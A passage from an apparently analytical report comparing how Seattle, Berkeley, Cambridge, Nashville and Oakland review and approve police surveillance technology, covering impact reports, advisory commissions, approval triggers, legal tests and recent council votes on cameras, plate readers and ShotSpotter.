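| Surveillance technology, but exempt | 1 | 2 |
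| Covered by an existing impact report | 0 | 11 |
| New impact report needed | 0 | 1 |

All 11 technologies that came under an existing report were for the police. Seven, including password-cracking software and tools for copying the contents of phones, came under one report on extracting data from computers and mobile devices. The others were GPS trackers, a bomb squad robot, a covert camera and hidden recording devices. Three of the 11 requests mention a "FIFA grant", for the soccer World Cup that Seattle helped host that summer. This may explain part of the increase.

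Once the council has approved a category of technology, the police can buy more products in that category without another vote, unless the new product amounts to a material change. This efficiently avoids hearings on routine replacements, but it also means that the council's early decisions matter more than they may have seemed to at the time. The pattern goes back to at least 2019, when the privacy office reviewed 288 applicable technologies and projects. The only two that changed the master list were police forensic tools that the office matched to an existing entry.

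Officials do not always apply the purpose test strictly, as the drones show. The fire department says the drones will send live video to the operator or the commander at the scene, and that it will neither record the video nor use it to identify anyone. A narrow reading of the definition would exclude such drones as firefighting tools. The privacy office still required an impact report because the drones raised reasonable concerns about civil liberties.

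### How a mistake would come to light

A wrong decision can let a surveillance product through as ordinary software or place a new kind of product under an old approval. Seattle publishes enough for an outsider to question a decision, but often not enough to determine whether it was wrong. An appendix lists the 90 negative decisions from the second quarter of 2026, and the sample forms contain a short description of the product and a column of standard answers. If the description leaves out a feature, a reader has no reason to suspect the omission.

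In all 11 decisions that relied on existing reports, the privacy office used the same paragraph to state that the technology is not a material change. For some products, it added that they replaced older equipment. For the bomb squad's robot, a model called Spot, it added only a link to the earlier legislation. The 2017 master list described the police's robots as "non-recording", while according to the 2026 entry, Spot collects personally identifiable data. The two descriptions may be compatible, since a robot can transmit video without saving it. A councilmember would have to compare the product with the approved report to find out.

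The inspector general and the city auditor are better placed to check, because the ordinance requires them to review each year whether departments comply. Their letter for 2019 repeated the privacy office's figures but did not describe any check of the decisions behind them. The inspector general also did not assess any police technology that year, because the council had not yet approved any of the police's impact reports.

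The process is weakest when nobody submits a request. The city promises that the chief technology officer will tell the council about any technology "discovered to have been acquired outside of this process", but someone has to discover it first, as a newspaper did with Geofeedia. Officials have also failed to recognize algorithms in tools that were already on the list, so listing a tool doesn't guarantee that they understand it.

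The chief technology officer must also order departments to stop using technology that breaks the ordinance. If the violation stems from a wrong determination by the officer's own staff, the department will have relied on it in good faith, and the officer would have to accept that the staff were wrong before ordering the department to stop. The council can correct the determination without waiting for the officer, but only if a councilmember, an auditor or a member of the public has found the mistaken entry in a list of a hundred.

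## Writing the impact report and consulting the public

Once a city has classed a product as surveillance technology, the department that wants it has to explain it to councilmembers who may never have heard of it. Seattle, Berkeley and Cambridge require an impact report that does this, along with written rules on how staff may use the technology and its data. The department has to follow these rules for as long as it uses the technology.

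Nashville's ordinance appears to require no impact report and to rely on a public hearing before the council votes. Councilmembers there depend more on what a department chooses to tell them and on the questions they think to ask. License plate readers are a partial exception, because since 2022 the ordinance has listed the purposes for which departments may use them. In the other cities, a use policy lists the permitted purposes.

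### What the documents must contain

Under the ordinance that the Seattle City Council passed in 2017, a department's impact report must describe both the proposed use of a technology and its "reasonably foreseeable surveillance capabilities" outside that use. For example, if the police want cameras to help them respond to shootings, and the software can also search for everyone in a red jacket, the report must mention the search function even if the police don't plan to use it. The council therefore learns about capabilities that matter little under Seattle's purpose test.

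The report must also set out detailed rules on who may use the technology and when, how long the city keeps the data, who may look at it, and which outside bodies will receive it and why they need it. The department must store the data so that an auditor can search for a particular record and confirm that it has been deleted. The section on costs must list any free products a vendor is offering, so the council should at least learn about a free trial.

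Berkeley's version, the Surveillance Acquisition Report, has 11 parts. City of Berkeley's *Surveillance Technology Use and Community Safety Ordinance*, as the council passed it in March 2018, requires the report to summarize the alternatives the city considered and to describe comparable governments' experience with the same technology. Seattle's law requires neither. The summary of alternatives can change the debate, because a council that sees only a camera proposal will compare cameras with doing nothing, when better street lighting might also have helped. But the summary need only cover the alternatives, "if any", that the city considered, so a department that considered none can say so.

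| Subject | Seattle | Berkeley | Cambridge (report form) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | Includes foreseeable ones beyond the proposed use | How it works, with the manufacturer's product descriptions | How it works and collects data |
| Evidence of benefit | Supporting data or research, if available | Experience of comparable governments, if available | No question |
| Alternatives | Not required | Any that the city considered | No question |
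| Vendors and other outsiders | Who gets access or data, and under what restrictions | Whether a vendor will hold the data and may share or sell it | No question; the separate policy form covers sharing |
| Effect on particular groups | Disparate impacts, with a mitigation plan | Disparate impacts, with measures that could reduce them | "Privacy impact" only |
| Public comments | All comments, with the department's replies | Not required | No question |
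| Cost | Purchase, running costs, savings and funding | Purchase, running costs and funding | Purchase, running costs and funding |

Seattle puts the rules for using a technology inside the impact report, and the council approves the whole document by ordinance. The department may then use the technology only as the report allows, and a material change to the report requires another ordinance. This gives the rules considerable legal weight, but they can be hard to find in a document as long as Seattle's first two reports.

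Berkeley separates the acquisition report from the Surveillance Use Policy. The city manager submits the report for review, while the council approves the policy, which must "reflect" the report. The policy must state which uses the city allows and prohibits, and it must include legally enforceable sanctions for intentional violations. Because the policy is a separate document, an officer checking whether a search is allowed has much less to read.

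Cambridge requires the least paperwork. Its impact report form has five questions, which cover how the technology works, its purpose, where and when the city will deploy it, its effect on privacy, and its cost. A citywide use policy sets some common rules, such as collecting no more data than the purpose requires, and each department that uses surveillance technology must name a compliance officer. A department completes a second form, with ten questions about the rules for a specific technology, only if the citywide policy does not address that technology.

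That condition is hard to apply because the citywide policy lists purposes rather than technologies. It gives 13 purposes for departments other than the police, but use is "not limited to" them. The section on the police has no such list and consists mainly of special powers and exceptions. If a department decides that the general policy is enough, nobody has to write down what it may not do with a particular tool. The report form also has no question about race or income. The policy requires department heads to explain any disparity that affects marginalized communities, but someone who only fills in the form could easily miss this.

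### Who reads the documents before the council does

In Seattle, a department must hold at least one community meeting before it asks for approval, take comments and respond in writing. The ordinance says that meetings "should" be accessible, be held in the communities that the technology would affect, and be announced in several languages. The impact report must include every comment and figures on who attended, so councilmembers can see whether the people the technology would affect were there.

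Seattle's 2017 ordinance did not specify how outside experts would take part. It required the mayor's administration to convene a group to recommend a method by the end of that year, and the council added a permanent Community Surveillance Working Group in 2018. According to the City of Seattle's *Surveillance Advisory Working Group*, the group's main role is to assess each impact report for effects on civil rights and for disparate effects on communities of color and other marginalized communities. The chief technology officer must respond to its recommendations in writing. The council receives the department's report, the group's assessment and the officer's response together. This is more than most councils get, but the council does not have to follow the group's advice.

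Berkeley sends each proposed use policy to its Police Review Commission, a civilian oversight body that the Police Accountability Board has since replaced. Under the 2018 text, the commission has 30 days to recommend approval, object, suggest changes or take no action. The city manager can proceed even if the commission objects or takes no action. The commission also receives the acquisition report, but it votes only on the policy. Its expertise is in police conduct, which helps it review policies for body-worn cameras but may help less with a vendor's data contract. The ordinance does not require a community meeting.

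Cambridge has no comparable advisory body. Department heads send their documents to the city manager, who submits them to the council. In GovTech's *Does Your City Need a Local Privacy Commission?*, Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts said that councillors in Cambridge and Somerville had attended to privacy and sought voters' views without such a body. Crockford thought the essential thing was that councillors take the process seriously. That may well be right, but it makes the quality of the review depend on who is elected to the council.

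### Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission

Oakland, Berkeley's neighbor, has a stronger form of expert review. It set up its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents learned that a surveillance project meant for the port and airport had grown to cover the whole city. The commission has nine unpaid members, none of whom may hold elected office. Together they must have experience in fields such as civil rights, government transparency, law enforcement and technology security.

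The commission's main advantage is that it hears about proposals early. Under Oakland City Council's 2021 *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64*, city staff must notify the commission's chair before they apply for a grant or invite vendor proposals for new surveillance technology. The item then goes on the agenda of the commission's next meeting, possibly before the city has chosen a product.

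Staff come back later with an impact report and a use policy, and the commission recommends that the council adopt, modify or reject the policy. If the commission proposes changes, staff must present them to the council. The commission has 90 days to make a recommendation, three times as long as Berkeley's, after which staff can go to the council without one.

The commission also gets better information. Oakland's impact report must give the costs and benefits of each alternative and explain why each one is inadequate. It must include "any known adverse information" about the technology, such as failures or civil rights abuses elsewhere. It must also identify safeguards that "will be" implemented, whereas Berkeley's report describes safeguards that "can be implemented".

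Even so, the commission can only advise and can't compel a department to produce anything. Brian Hofer, who was its chair when GovTech interviewed him in about 2022, recommended the model to other cities but said that members are "forced to take things at face value". They have no clearance to look inside criminal databases and check the figures police give them. Hofer accused the police of repeatedly lying to the commission, and he and his organization sued over license plate reader records. Joe DeVries, the city's chief privacy officer, gave a more innocent explanation, saying that newer staff had misunderstood how long they could keep the data and that officers had stopped doing audits when the auditing software became outdated.

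Hofer's remedy was to add an inspector general who could audit on the commission's behalf and lawyers who could make agencies comply. Seattle already has an inspector general for the police, who may also write an equity assessment of a technology the police want to buy. A city that combined Seattle's inspector general with Oakland's commission would be much more likely to catch a misleading report.

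Relying on volunteers also keeps the commission from accurately reflecting the city's population. Hofer noted that he had no children and controlled his own schedule, and that people without free time probably can't serve.

### Seattle's 2024 report on street cameras

The police cameras that Seattle approved in October 2024 went through the city's whole process, including the working group. But before residents commented, the city had already set aside $1.5 million in its 2024 budget for a pilot project with street cameras and gunshot locators. The council could still refuse the project, because it had barred anyone from spending the money until it passed another ordinance.

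The city published draft impact reports early in 2024 for three technologies: the cameras, the gunshot locators, and software for a "real-time crime center" that shows video, emergency calls and officers' locations on one screen. The Urbanist, a Seattle news site, published a critical response that February, noting that the drafts gave "unprecedented staffing shortages" as a reason for the project. That raised an obvious question, whether cameras were a better use of the money than hiring or other measures, but Seattle's law does not require the city to address this in its reports.

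The City of Seattle's *An Ordinance relating to surveillance technology implementation*, which approved the cameras, describes a pilot in areas where gun violence, human trafficking and persistent felony crime are concentrated. The cameras would cover only public places such as streets and sidewalks, and signs would notify people of them. Academic experts would evaluate the results, and the city would then decide whether to continue, change, move or end the pilot.

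The council approved the pilot over the objections of the working group and the city's Office for Civil Rights (Sundberg, 2025). Sundberg (2024) reported in *Harrell's Expanded Surveillance Program Clears Hurdle in Seattle Council* that the ACLU complained the city had rushed the proposals without fully considering the concerns of the working group and the public. The gunshot locators were no longer in the package when the council's public safety committee voted in September, and the committee authorized only the cameras and the crime center software.

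The council accepted the impact report and put further conditions in the ordinance. Most of them concern who can get hold of the footage:

- The police must report each year how many subpoenas, warrants and public records requests they received for camera data, and how many came from outside Washington State.
- The police must follow their redaction rules when they release footage, including protections for crime victims, minors and health care facilities, unless a court order or the law requires otherwise.
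- The council asked the police to have the crime center's software vendor notify them of any warrant or subpoena for the center's data, and hire lawyers to challenge it. The ordinance mentions requests related to reproductive or gender-affirming health care.

These conditions respond to the real danger that another state could use Seattle's data to prosecute someone for care that is legal in Washington. But the vendor clause is only a request to the police, who did not have to put it in the contract. None of the conditions reduces the number of cameras or limits what officers may do with live video.

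Another condition in the ordinance made expansion more likely by requiring the police to study the feasibility and cost of cameras in more areas, such as Alki and Harbor Avenue in West Seattle, and for problems outside the pilot's original purpose, such as illegal street racing. The police were also due to report on evaluations at the end of 2025 and the end of 2026. The council approved a material update for the cameras on September 9, 2025, before either report was due and less than a year after the original vote, according to a City of Seattle list of changes to impact reports.

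PubliCola, another local news site, wrote that the impact report, apparently for this expansion, was attached to the bill "almost as an afterthought". The city had not finished the report when the first cameras went up. The council had already approved those cameras, so installing them broke no rule, but the city was preparing to expand the system when it had hardly any experience of running it. Residents had two weeks to comment. Their comments filled more than 110 pages, and most opposed more police surveillance in their neighborhoods.

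An impact report should settle early what legal standard officers have to meet before they use a technology. Seattle's reports must state that standard, "if any." An outside audit of the crime center has since recommended that investigators get a warrant to search the footage, according to Barnett in *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center*.

### Why the evidence in a report can be weak

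Some of the text in an impact report comes from the company selling the product. Berkeley and Oakland require manufacturers' product descriptions, and Oakland also requires their manuals. A manual can be useful because it may describe features the department never mentioned. A product description is usually marketing, but a department with no engineers may have little else to rely on when it explains how a system works. None of the four cities' rules described here requires the product to be independently tested or the report to include error rates.

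Impact reports can also claim benefits without evidence. Seattle requires data or research only "if available", and Cambridge's form has no question about evidence. When Seattle's council approved the street cameras, it stated that the new technologies "will help" the city aid victims and hold those responsible for gun violence accountable, but in the same ordinance it commissioned an evaluation of how the pilot worked. A pilot is sensible when evidence is scarce, but its results can inform the decision to expand only if the council waits for them.

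Oakland's requirement to report a technology's failures elsewhere is probably the best of these safeguards, because it gives the department a reason to ask other cities about them. Reviewers can check the answer by asking the same cities, without access to police records.

### Workload and secrecy

The main practical difficulty for departments is the amount of work, which put Seattle far behind schedule in the law's early years. DeVries, who was Oakland's chief privacy officer while holding several other city government jobs, thought more privacy staff would solve many of the commission's problems. But he also called the paperwork "a learning experience for every staff member that goes through it". Many departments had never thought carefully about privacy before they had to fill in the forms.

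Oakland tried to reduce the work without weakening the reports. The Oakland City Council's 2021 text aims to spare departments a new round of approval when the council has already approved a use policy for the technology. It also excludes police records and dispatch systems on the ground that they pose no significant risk to civil liberties. Cambridge saves time by requiring less information about every technology. Oakland's approach seems better, because a short form like Cambridge's saves the most effort on the complicated systems that need a long explanation. The weakness of Oakland's approach is that someone must judge correctly which systems are harmless, and a records system can gain new analytical features after the city has exempted it.

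Police also have reasons to keep some details secret, and the laws allow this. Berkeley's report needs to give only the "general location(s)" where a technology may be used, and Oakland's may describe locations in general terms. Seattle requires a plan for marking visible devices with the name of the responsible department, unless the department explains why a label would make the surveillance ineffective. These allowances do the public little harm, because a council can decide whether police should own tracking devices, and how long they may keep the data, without knowing whose cars are being tracked.

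Cambridge gives its police commissioner more discretion. When officers are using a technology under a warrant, the commissioner may withhold information about it if the law forbids its release, or if the commissioner decides that disclosing details of its current use would compromise public safety. In the second case, the information must appear in the next annual report after the commissioner decides that the danger has passed. The policy sets no time limit for that decision, so the council may not learn that anything is missing until the commissioner chooses to disclose it.

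## What the council must decide, and the limits on its power

A council can refuse a technology only if it is asked in time, so the ordinances list steps that a department may not take without a council vote. In Seattle, a department needs an ordinance to acquire a surveillance technology and another to make a material change to the technology's impact report. The other three cities list more steps, partly because police can get equipment without buying it.

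### What triggers a vote

Berkeley has the most complete list, which its council restated in a 2019 amendment, *Ordinance No. 7,676-N.S*. The city manager must put each request on the council's "Action Calendar", which keeps it off the consent agenda.

| Step | Berkeley | Nashville | Cambridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Funding | Vote before seeking or accepting a grant or donation | Vote before accepting state or federal money or a donation | Vote before funding a technology |
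| Acquisition | Vote, even if the technology is free | Vote, even if it is free, but only for "new" technology | Vote |
| New use | Vote for a new purpose or manner of use | No separate trigger | New impact report for a new purpose, manner or location |
| Outside agreements | Vote to share a technology or its data, or to widen a vendor's rights | Vote if a private party gives or gets something of value, or if the agreement concerns interstate highways | Police may exchange data with outside bodies without a vote |

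Nashville's funding rule applies one step later than Berkeley's. Nashville's police can apply for a federal grant and win it before anyone asks the council, so members who object have to turn down money already on offer.

Cambridge's history shows why a city needs several triggers for council approval. Federal emergency-management grants to the city of Boston paid for Cambridge's ShotSpotter sensors, according to Cambridge Day's *Council drops ShotSpotter in close vote* (2026). A rule about use would cover the sensors even if a rule about Cambridge's own grant applications did not. In 2009 the Department of Homeland Security installed eight cameras on Cambridge streets, but the city never turned them on because of a public outcry. A later law that covered only acquisition would not have applied to them. The Appeal's *Cambridge Asserts Community Control over Surveillance Technology* noted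 in 2018 that the city now needed the council's approval to turn them on.

Nashville's list is weakest on agreements to share data. The rule on private agreements doesn't apply if a shop owner gives police a live camera feed and gets nothing in return. The rule on agreements with other governments covers only interstate highways, so Nashville could apparently agree to receive Belle Meade's plate reader data without a vote. Cambridge police can obtain data from another town's plate reader without approval, though they need approval to buy their own.

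### What form approval takes

Seattle's council approves a surveillance technology by ordinance, while Nashville's does so by resolution after a public hearing. A resolution ranks below an ordinance, so Nashville's council cannot waive the rules in its surveillance law by resolution. Seattle's council can make an exception to an earlier ordinance when it approves a technology, because the approval is itself an ordinance.

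Berkeley's council also acts by resolution, accepting the acquisition report and approving the use policy. A single item on the council's May 7 agenda (City of Berkeley, 2026) combined a drone program, a system for community video streams and revised policies for fixed cameras. It also included a request for authority to spend up to $750,000 on Flock Safety drones and services over three years. A councilmember who supported the camera rules but not the drones would have needed to split the item. The council did separate out the video streams, which went to its public safety committee, according to a June agenda (City of Berkeley, 2026).

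In Cambridge the council votes on both the impact report and the use policy, but the policy may still be a draft. Police unions have to agree to some technologies before officers use them, and Councillor Paul Toner argued in 2025 that waiting for those talks would have delayed the council's vote on body cameras. The council had held that vote two years earlier, and the police were only starting to carry it out in 2025. Alex Marthews of Digital Fourth, a civil liberties group, objected that the drone proposal then before the council was "not a policy" but a set of suggestions, according to Cambridge Day's *Possibility of police drones surfaces legal dispute* (2025). Toner's argument is practical, but approving a draft gives the council less control over what the final rules allow.

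### The legal tests

Seattle's ordinance sets no test for approval, so councilmembers may give privacy, cost and public safety whatever weight they like. Berkeley and Nashville each require three findings. The first, nearly the same in both cities, is that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs.

For the second finding, on rights, Nashville's council must determine that the proposal "will safeguard civil liberties and civil rights". Berkeley's code uses stronger language, requiring safeguards "to the maximum extent possible while serving its intended purposes", but the last five words weaken the requirement. If a camera network is meant to let detectives look back over a month of video, the test does not require deleting the video after a day, because that would defeat the purpose. A department can therefore justify weaker safeguards by describing the technology's purpose broadly.

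The third finding is about alternatives, and its wording could change the result. Suppose the police want plate readers that keep every scan for a year, but a system that deletes scans after a month would solve almost as many cases. Berkeley's council may not approve the yearlong version if there is a feasible alternative "with similar utility" that intrudes less. In Nashville the alternative must be "as effective", so the police could argue that the one-month system doesn't qualify because it would miss a few cases. But Nashville's council also may not approve a technology if a cheaper method works equally well, even if that method is no better for privacy.

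Neither city requires a separate finding that a technology will not disproportionately burden any group, as the ACLU's current model bill does. Nashville's council also has to make its findings without an impact report, which makes it especially hard to compare a technology with the alternatives.

Cambridge's April 2018 draft would have required the council to balance people's right to privacy against public safety and the "investigative and prosecutorial functions" of the police. This applied to refusals as well as approvals, so the council would have had to consider what the police would lose before refusing. In Berkeley and Nashville, the council must make findings only when it approves.

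The draft also limited the council's vote in an unusual way. If the city manager or a court determined that approving or denying a use policy would "unlawfully obstruct" police investigations or prosecutions, the council was to "simply receive and discuss" the relevant parts. The manager runs the police department, so this clause would have let the official responsible for the proposal take the decision away from the council. The council revised the draft before passing it, so the balancing test and this clause may not reflect the current law.

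The final law is stronger than the draft in at least one respect. Under the draft, a council unhappy with an annual report could only recommend changes to the use policy or ask the manager to report back. The enacted section on annual reports, as a reader quoted it in a comment to Cambridge Day, lets the council "disapprove further use" of a technology.

### Whether the tests bind a council

Berkeley and Nashville do not require the council to explain its findings in writing. Berkeley's municipal code requires only a "determination". A council could meet that requirement by copying one sentence from the code into a resolution, and a judge could not learn from that sentence how members had weighed the evidence. Both cities also leave the question of alternatives to the council's "judgment".

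A court could still review some of this in Berkeley. City of Berkeley's *Acquisition and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2018), the chapter as first codified, allows a person who believes the city has violated the law to give written notice and, if the city has not fixed the problem within 90 days, ask a court for an injunction. A plaintiff would have a good argument if the council had made no determination, but would find it much harder to persuade a judge that the council had weighed the benefits wrongly. Courts are usually reluctant to replace an elected body's judgment with their own. The chapter gives only the council a right to cancel the vendor's contract.

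Nashville's 2017 ordinance has no enforcement section, so a challenger would need another legal basis to sue. Seattle's council does not have to make findings, so a court could review only the procedure. The tests probably have the most effect before the vote, when a councilmember can use them to insist that the department explain what alternatives it considered.

### Taking an approval back

Cambridge's lawyers and the ACLU disagreed in 2025 about whether the council could withdraw an approval. Kate Kleimola, the first assistant city solicitor, told a committee that the ordinance "did not explicitly give the council the authority to revoke its approval". Crockford, who had worked on the law, replied that the drafters had explicitly intended to give the council that power. The words "disapprove further use" support Crockford's reading, at least when the council acts on an annual report.

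Cambridge councillors have acted as though they had the power to stop surveillance technology already in use. In October 2025, after learning that the city's plate readers were already running, they asked unanimously for the police to turn them off until the council "votes to reinstate or revoke" them, according to Cambridge Day's *Cambridge wants surveillance tech paused until company addresses fears* (2025). In May 2026 the council voted to end ShotSpotter over the objections of the city manager and the acting police commissioner.

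Councillor Timothy Flaherty then argued that the ShotSpotter vote had skipped a required step, because a committee rather than the full council had held the hearings and analyzed the annual report. The ordinance doesn't specify which body must do this. The city's Law Department said that the vote complied with the ordinance, and the council rejected Flaherty's attempt to rescind it, as Cambridge Day's *Flaherty save ShotSpotter misfires* (2026) reports. The council reversed its decision in August, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge Surveillance Technology Resident Assembly Weighs ShotSpotter, Security Cameras in Second Meeting* (2026). Kleimola had advised that the council could not vote again on substantially the same question once it had approved a technology, but in practice the council has reopened the question in both directions.

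Berkeley's council can change a use policy after it reviews the annual report, and could presumably narrow the permitted uses until few remained. Nashville's 2017 ordinance has no procedure for withdrawing approval. The 2022 plate reader bill, in the version Mendes annotated, let the district attorney or the public defender ask the council to suspend the readers by resolution. Mendes thought this added nothing, since either official could already ask and the council could already agree.

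### Nashville's 50 percent rule

Nashville's council gave up some of its power in advance. Rosenberg's original bill required a vote before any department put an unmanned surveillance device on a public right-of-way. The enacted text, on the Nashville Metro Council's archive page, lets the number of devices of the same type grow by up to 50 percent without another vote. The increase is measured from the number in use when the ordinance took effect or when the council last approved such an installation, whichever is later.

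A department with 100 cameras at the baseline may therefore add 50 but needs the council's approval for the 51st. If the council approves even a few more when 150 cameras are in use, the baseline rises to 150, and the department may then add up to 75 more on its own.

The wording is ambiguous about repeated purchases. The natural reading is that a department can add 50 cameras in total without a vote, because the baseline is fixed. A department could argue that each batch counts separately, which would let it go from 100 cameras to 200 in two batches of 50. A court would probably reject that reading because it would make the limit almost meaningless. The limit does apply to each department separately, so two departments with 100 cameras each could add 100 between them.

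The allowance covers only installation. A department that wants to pay for its 50 cameras with a federal grant still needs a vote to accept the money. Fixed plate readers also have their own rules in subsection G.

The growth rule is probably still in force, because it is in subsection C and the 2022 plate reader bill replaced only subsection G. The council's changes since then have concerned plate readers and the network of police and private cameras.

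### Charters and independent officials

A council cannot use an ordinance to take powers the city's charter, its basic governing document, reserves for someone else. New York City's council can make the police disclose their surveillance technology but cannot veto it. When the disclosure law was still a bill, called the POST Act, EFF pointed out that it also gave the council no power to stop the police from using equipment in violation of their own published policy. A likely reason the law is weaker is that the charter gives the police commissioner control over how the department is run.

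Cambridge's council doesn't run the police department. In its order to end ShotSpotter, the council asked the city manager to direct the police to turn off the sensors and remove them within 90 days. Cambridge's ordinance does give the council the power to disapprove the technology, which New York's council lacks. The manager had argued against removal, but his own Law Department defended the council's vote.

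### State law and preemption

A state legislature can take the decision away from a city. In 2023, Nashville's council was about to decide whether to continue its license plate reader program after a six-month trial. William Lamberth, the majority leader of the Tennessee House, called the readers "life-saving technology" and told Axios that if cities did not use them, legislators would "probably reevaluate whether this is a local decision".

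The threat was credible because Nashville was already fighting the state in three lawsuits over laws that the city's legal director called unconstitutional, as Axios' *Republican lawmaker puts pressure on Nashville's license plate reader vote* reported. Mayor John Cooper cited the risk of state action as a reason to approve the program, arguing that Nashville's rules included audits and limits on data storage, while a program imposed by the state might not. Lamberth had not passed a law, but councilmembers now had to consider that they might lose control of the rules if they voted no.

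A state can also preempt a city's limits on data sharing after the council has approved the cameras. The 2022 Nashville bill restricted sharing "to the extent consistent with state or federal law". Mendes warned that the state could require every city to share its plate reader data with the state and with federal immigration authorities.

Other state laws leave cities some room. Tennessee had already limited how long agencies could store plate reader data when Nashville passed its ordinance in 2017. Because the state set only a maximum, the city could choose a shorter period, and the 2022 bill proposed ten days for most data. California's Senate Bill 34, passed in 2015, required agencies to publish a plate reader policy and take public comment before starting a program, and Berkeley could also require a council vote.

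Massachusetts can make a city keep data longer than its council wants. Cambridge's 2019 use policy commits the city to deleting surveillance data once it no longer needs it, but only after any retention period that the state's public records rules require. The city solicitor has to ask the state for any exception. In 2025, Crockford cited this to Cambridge councillors as a reason to look closely at what data the city collects and how long it keeps it, since a court could order the city to hand over whatever it still had.

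## How the four councils have voted

Since 2022, the four councils have approved most of the surveillance technology put before them, usually with conditions. The few outright refusals are recent. Nashville's council turned down 15 downtown cameras in 2026. Cambridge's council voted that May to end gunshot detection, then brought it back in August.

### Seattle

On February 28, 2023, Seattle's council unanimously approved six technologies that its police were already using. The six were the mapping program GeoTime, remotely operated vehicles, crash forensics, hidden GPS trackers, hidden cameras, and tools for extracting data from phones and computers. City records date the approval of the GPS trackers to March, presumably because the mayor still had to sign the bills.

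Oron reported in *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* that the council required the police to analyze the tools' effects on equity, keep audit logs and write a policy against arming the remotely operated vehicles. It declined to require a warrant before officers extract data from a phone, to limit GeoTime to the most serious crimes, or to ban a GeoTime feature that looks up a person's social media use. Apart from the ban on weapons, the council's conditions created records but did not restrict what officers could do.

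Only three of the committee's five members attended each of the two meetings on the technologies, and only one, Lisa Herbold, proposed any amendments there. Seattle's outside working group had made many recommendations, but the chief technology officer adopted none of them in the formal response, saying that police policy or the impact reports already covered the concerns. Cynthia Spiess, a security researcher who had followed the reviews for years, thought the city had little incentive to restrict tools it had already paid for. Detectives were also already using phone extraction tools, so rejecting one would have taken it away in the middle of their cases.

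Street cameras were a new technology for the police, so the council had a freer choice in October 2024. It approved them, with the reporting duties and limits on releasing footage described earlier. The preamble to the City of Seattle's ordinance also says that the police "will create a public-facing dashboard" on how they use the technologies, and it expresses support for an "omnibus" policy covering all surveillance technology. Neither commitment appears in the numbered sections, which give the police their instructions. Barnett reported in *This Week on PubliCola* that two years later the police had finished neither the dashboard nor the policy.

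On September 9, 2025, the council voted 7–2 to expand the cameras to the stadium district, the Capitol Hill nightlife area and the streets around Garfield High School. This vote drew much more opposition. More than 100 people and organizations opposed the bill at the meeting, according to Axios' *Seattle expands real-time surveillance tools*, and 16 state legislators signed a letter against it. The city's Community Police Commission also criticized it. Bob Kettle, who chairs the public safety committee, replied that Seattle had some of the strongest safeguards in the country, including a ban on facial recognition and oversight by three accountability bodies.

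Seattle's Office for Civil Rights called the tools unproven and asked for stricter limits on their use. It also wanted the police to delete footage after 7 to 14 days rather than up to 30. This would have changed little in practice, since the police told Axios that they typically delete footage after five days unless they need it as evidence. But that was only their usual practice, and in November 2026 auditors found that the police could still keep footage for up to 30 days without changing any written policy.

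#### The mayor's pause

The council allowed the police to install the cameras but did not require the city to do so. Katie Wilson, who succeeded Bruce Harrell as mayor, paused the expansion soon after taking office in 2026 and ordered a privacy and data governance audit from the Policing Project at New York University. She made an exception for the cameras near the stadiums. The city switched them on during the World Cup because of what Wilson called a "credible threat" and switched them off afterward.

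The audit came out on November 9. *Wilson Restarts Police Camera Expansion* (Nash, 2026) reports that it cost about $233,000 and made 19 recommendations. *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle* (Barnett, 2026) reports that Wilson announced the next day that the expansion would go ahead, subject to some of those recommendations. The city reconnected the stadium cameras at once. Wilson expected the cameras in the other two areas to go up within four to six months and the new safeguards to take up to six months, so some cameras could be running before the safeguards are ready.

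The auditors took no position on whether to expand, but they called the evidence that this kind of surveillance prevents or solves crime "thin". The police had reported that their real-time crime center assisted in 17 homicide cases in 2025 and helped close 10 of them. However, the department counted any action by an analyst as assistance, even checking a camera that showed nothing useful. Wilson accepted that no controlled experiment had shown the cameras to work. She said that conversations with officers and crime center staff, and the argument that a short-staffed department needs all the help it can get, had persuaded her.

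Wilson left out the auditors' most ambitious recommendation, that police get a warrant before searching old footage to trace where someone has been. She said the police don't use the cameras that way. A police spokesman confirmed this to Barnett and explained that following someone from camera to camera is cumbersome with the current software. This difficulty is a weak safeguard, because the software may improve and the department has no policy against the practice.

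Wilson could stop and restart the cameras without a new vote, so councilmembers who disagreed with her had to look for other ways to intervene. Kettle had called the pause "unconscionable" and welcomed its end. Councilmember Eddie Lin wanted to wait for a separate study of whether the system is effective against crime, due in early 2027 from the city's inspector general and the University of Pennsylvania. "We were supposed to be getting these reports before we expanded further," he said.

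Alexis Mercedes Rinck turned to the budget. Her amendment, which the council was considering in mid-November, would hold back up to $400,000 for the expansion until the city met three conditions, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle residents express concerns over CCTV rollout* (2026):

- Analysts at the crime center would have to give a case number or a justification before they opened a camera feed.
- Anyone searching plate reader data would have to give a case number and a justification.
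- The city would have to write criteria for connecting private cameras to the center.

These are ordinary rules for a police database, and the council could have written them into the 2024 ordinance that approved the cameras or the 2025 ordinance that expanded them. KIRO 7 asked the police how many searches were tied to a case or incident, but the police could not supply the figure before the station published its story.

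### Nashville

Nashville's council voted on plate readers three times in 18 months. In February 2022 it voted 22–14 for a bill that replaced the city's ban. In December 2022 it voted 22–13, with one abstention, to let the program move to its next stage. In August 2023, after a six-month trial, it approved full use by 24–14, again with one abstention.

The vote totals hardly changed, although the trial was supposed to give members new evidence, possibly because most members had already made up their minds about plate readers in principle. The threat that the state might take over the decision also complicated the last vote. The August vote allowed the police to run a permanent program, but it is unclear whether they ever started one.

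Plate readers have become less popular in Tennessee since then. *Tennessee police want license plate readers. Many Tennesseans don't* (West, 2026) describes a "sweeping public backlash" across the state, while police agencies continued to support the technology.

In 2026 the council refused a much smaller purchase. The police wanted 15 new downtown cameras for $150,000, about 1 percent of a $15 million downtown safety plan. The money came from a state grant program, but the Nashville Downtown Partnership, a private group, had applied for it on the city's behalf because the mayor's office said the city could not meet the state's short deadline. The full agreement stalled in late 2025 over surveillance and private control of public safety spending, so the council considered its parts separately.

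Nashville's Metro Council rejected the cameras 20–15, with three abstentions, and approved an armored rescue vehicle, a mobile command post and a tactical support post, which together cost $3.23 million. The most intrusive parts of the plan had been dropped before the camera vote. NewsChannel 5's *Metro Council reject controversial upgraded surveillance camera plan* reported that earlier versions had also included facial recognition and two AI surveillance tools, LeoSight and Fivecast. The council removed the two tools by amendment after a public outcry over their ability to track individuals and detect "emotions" in online data.

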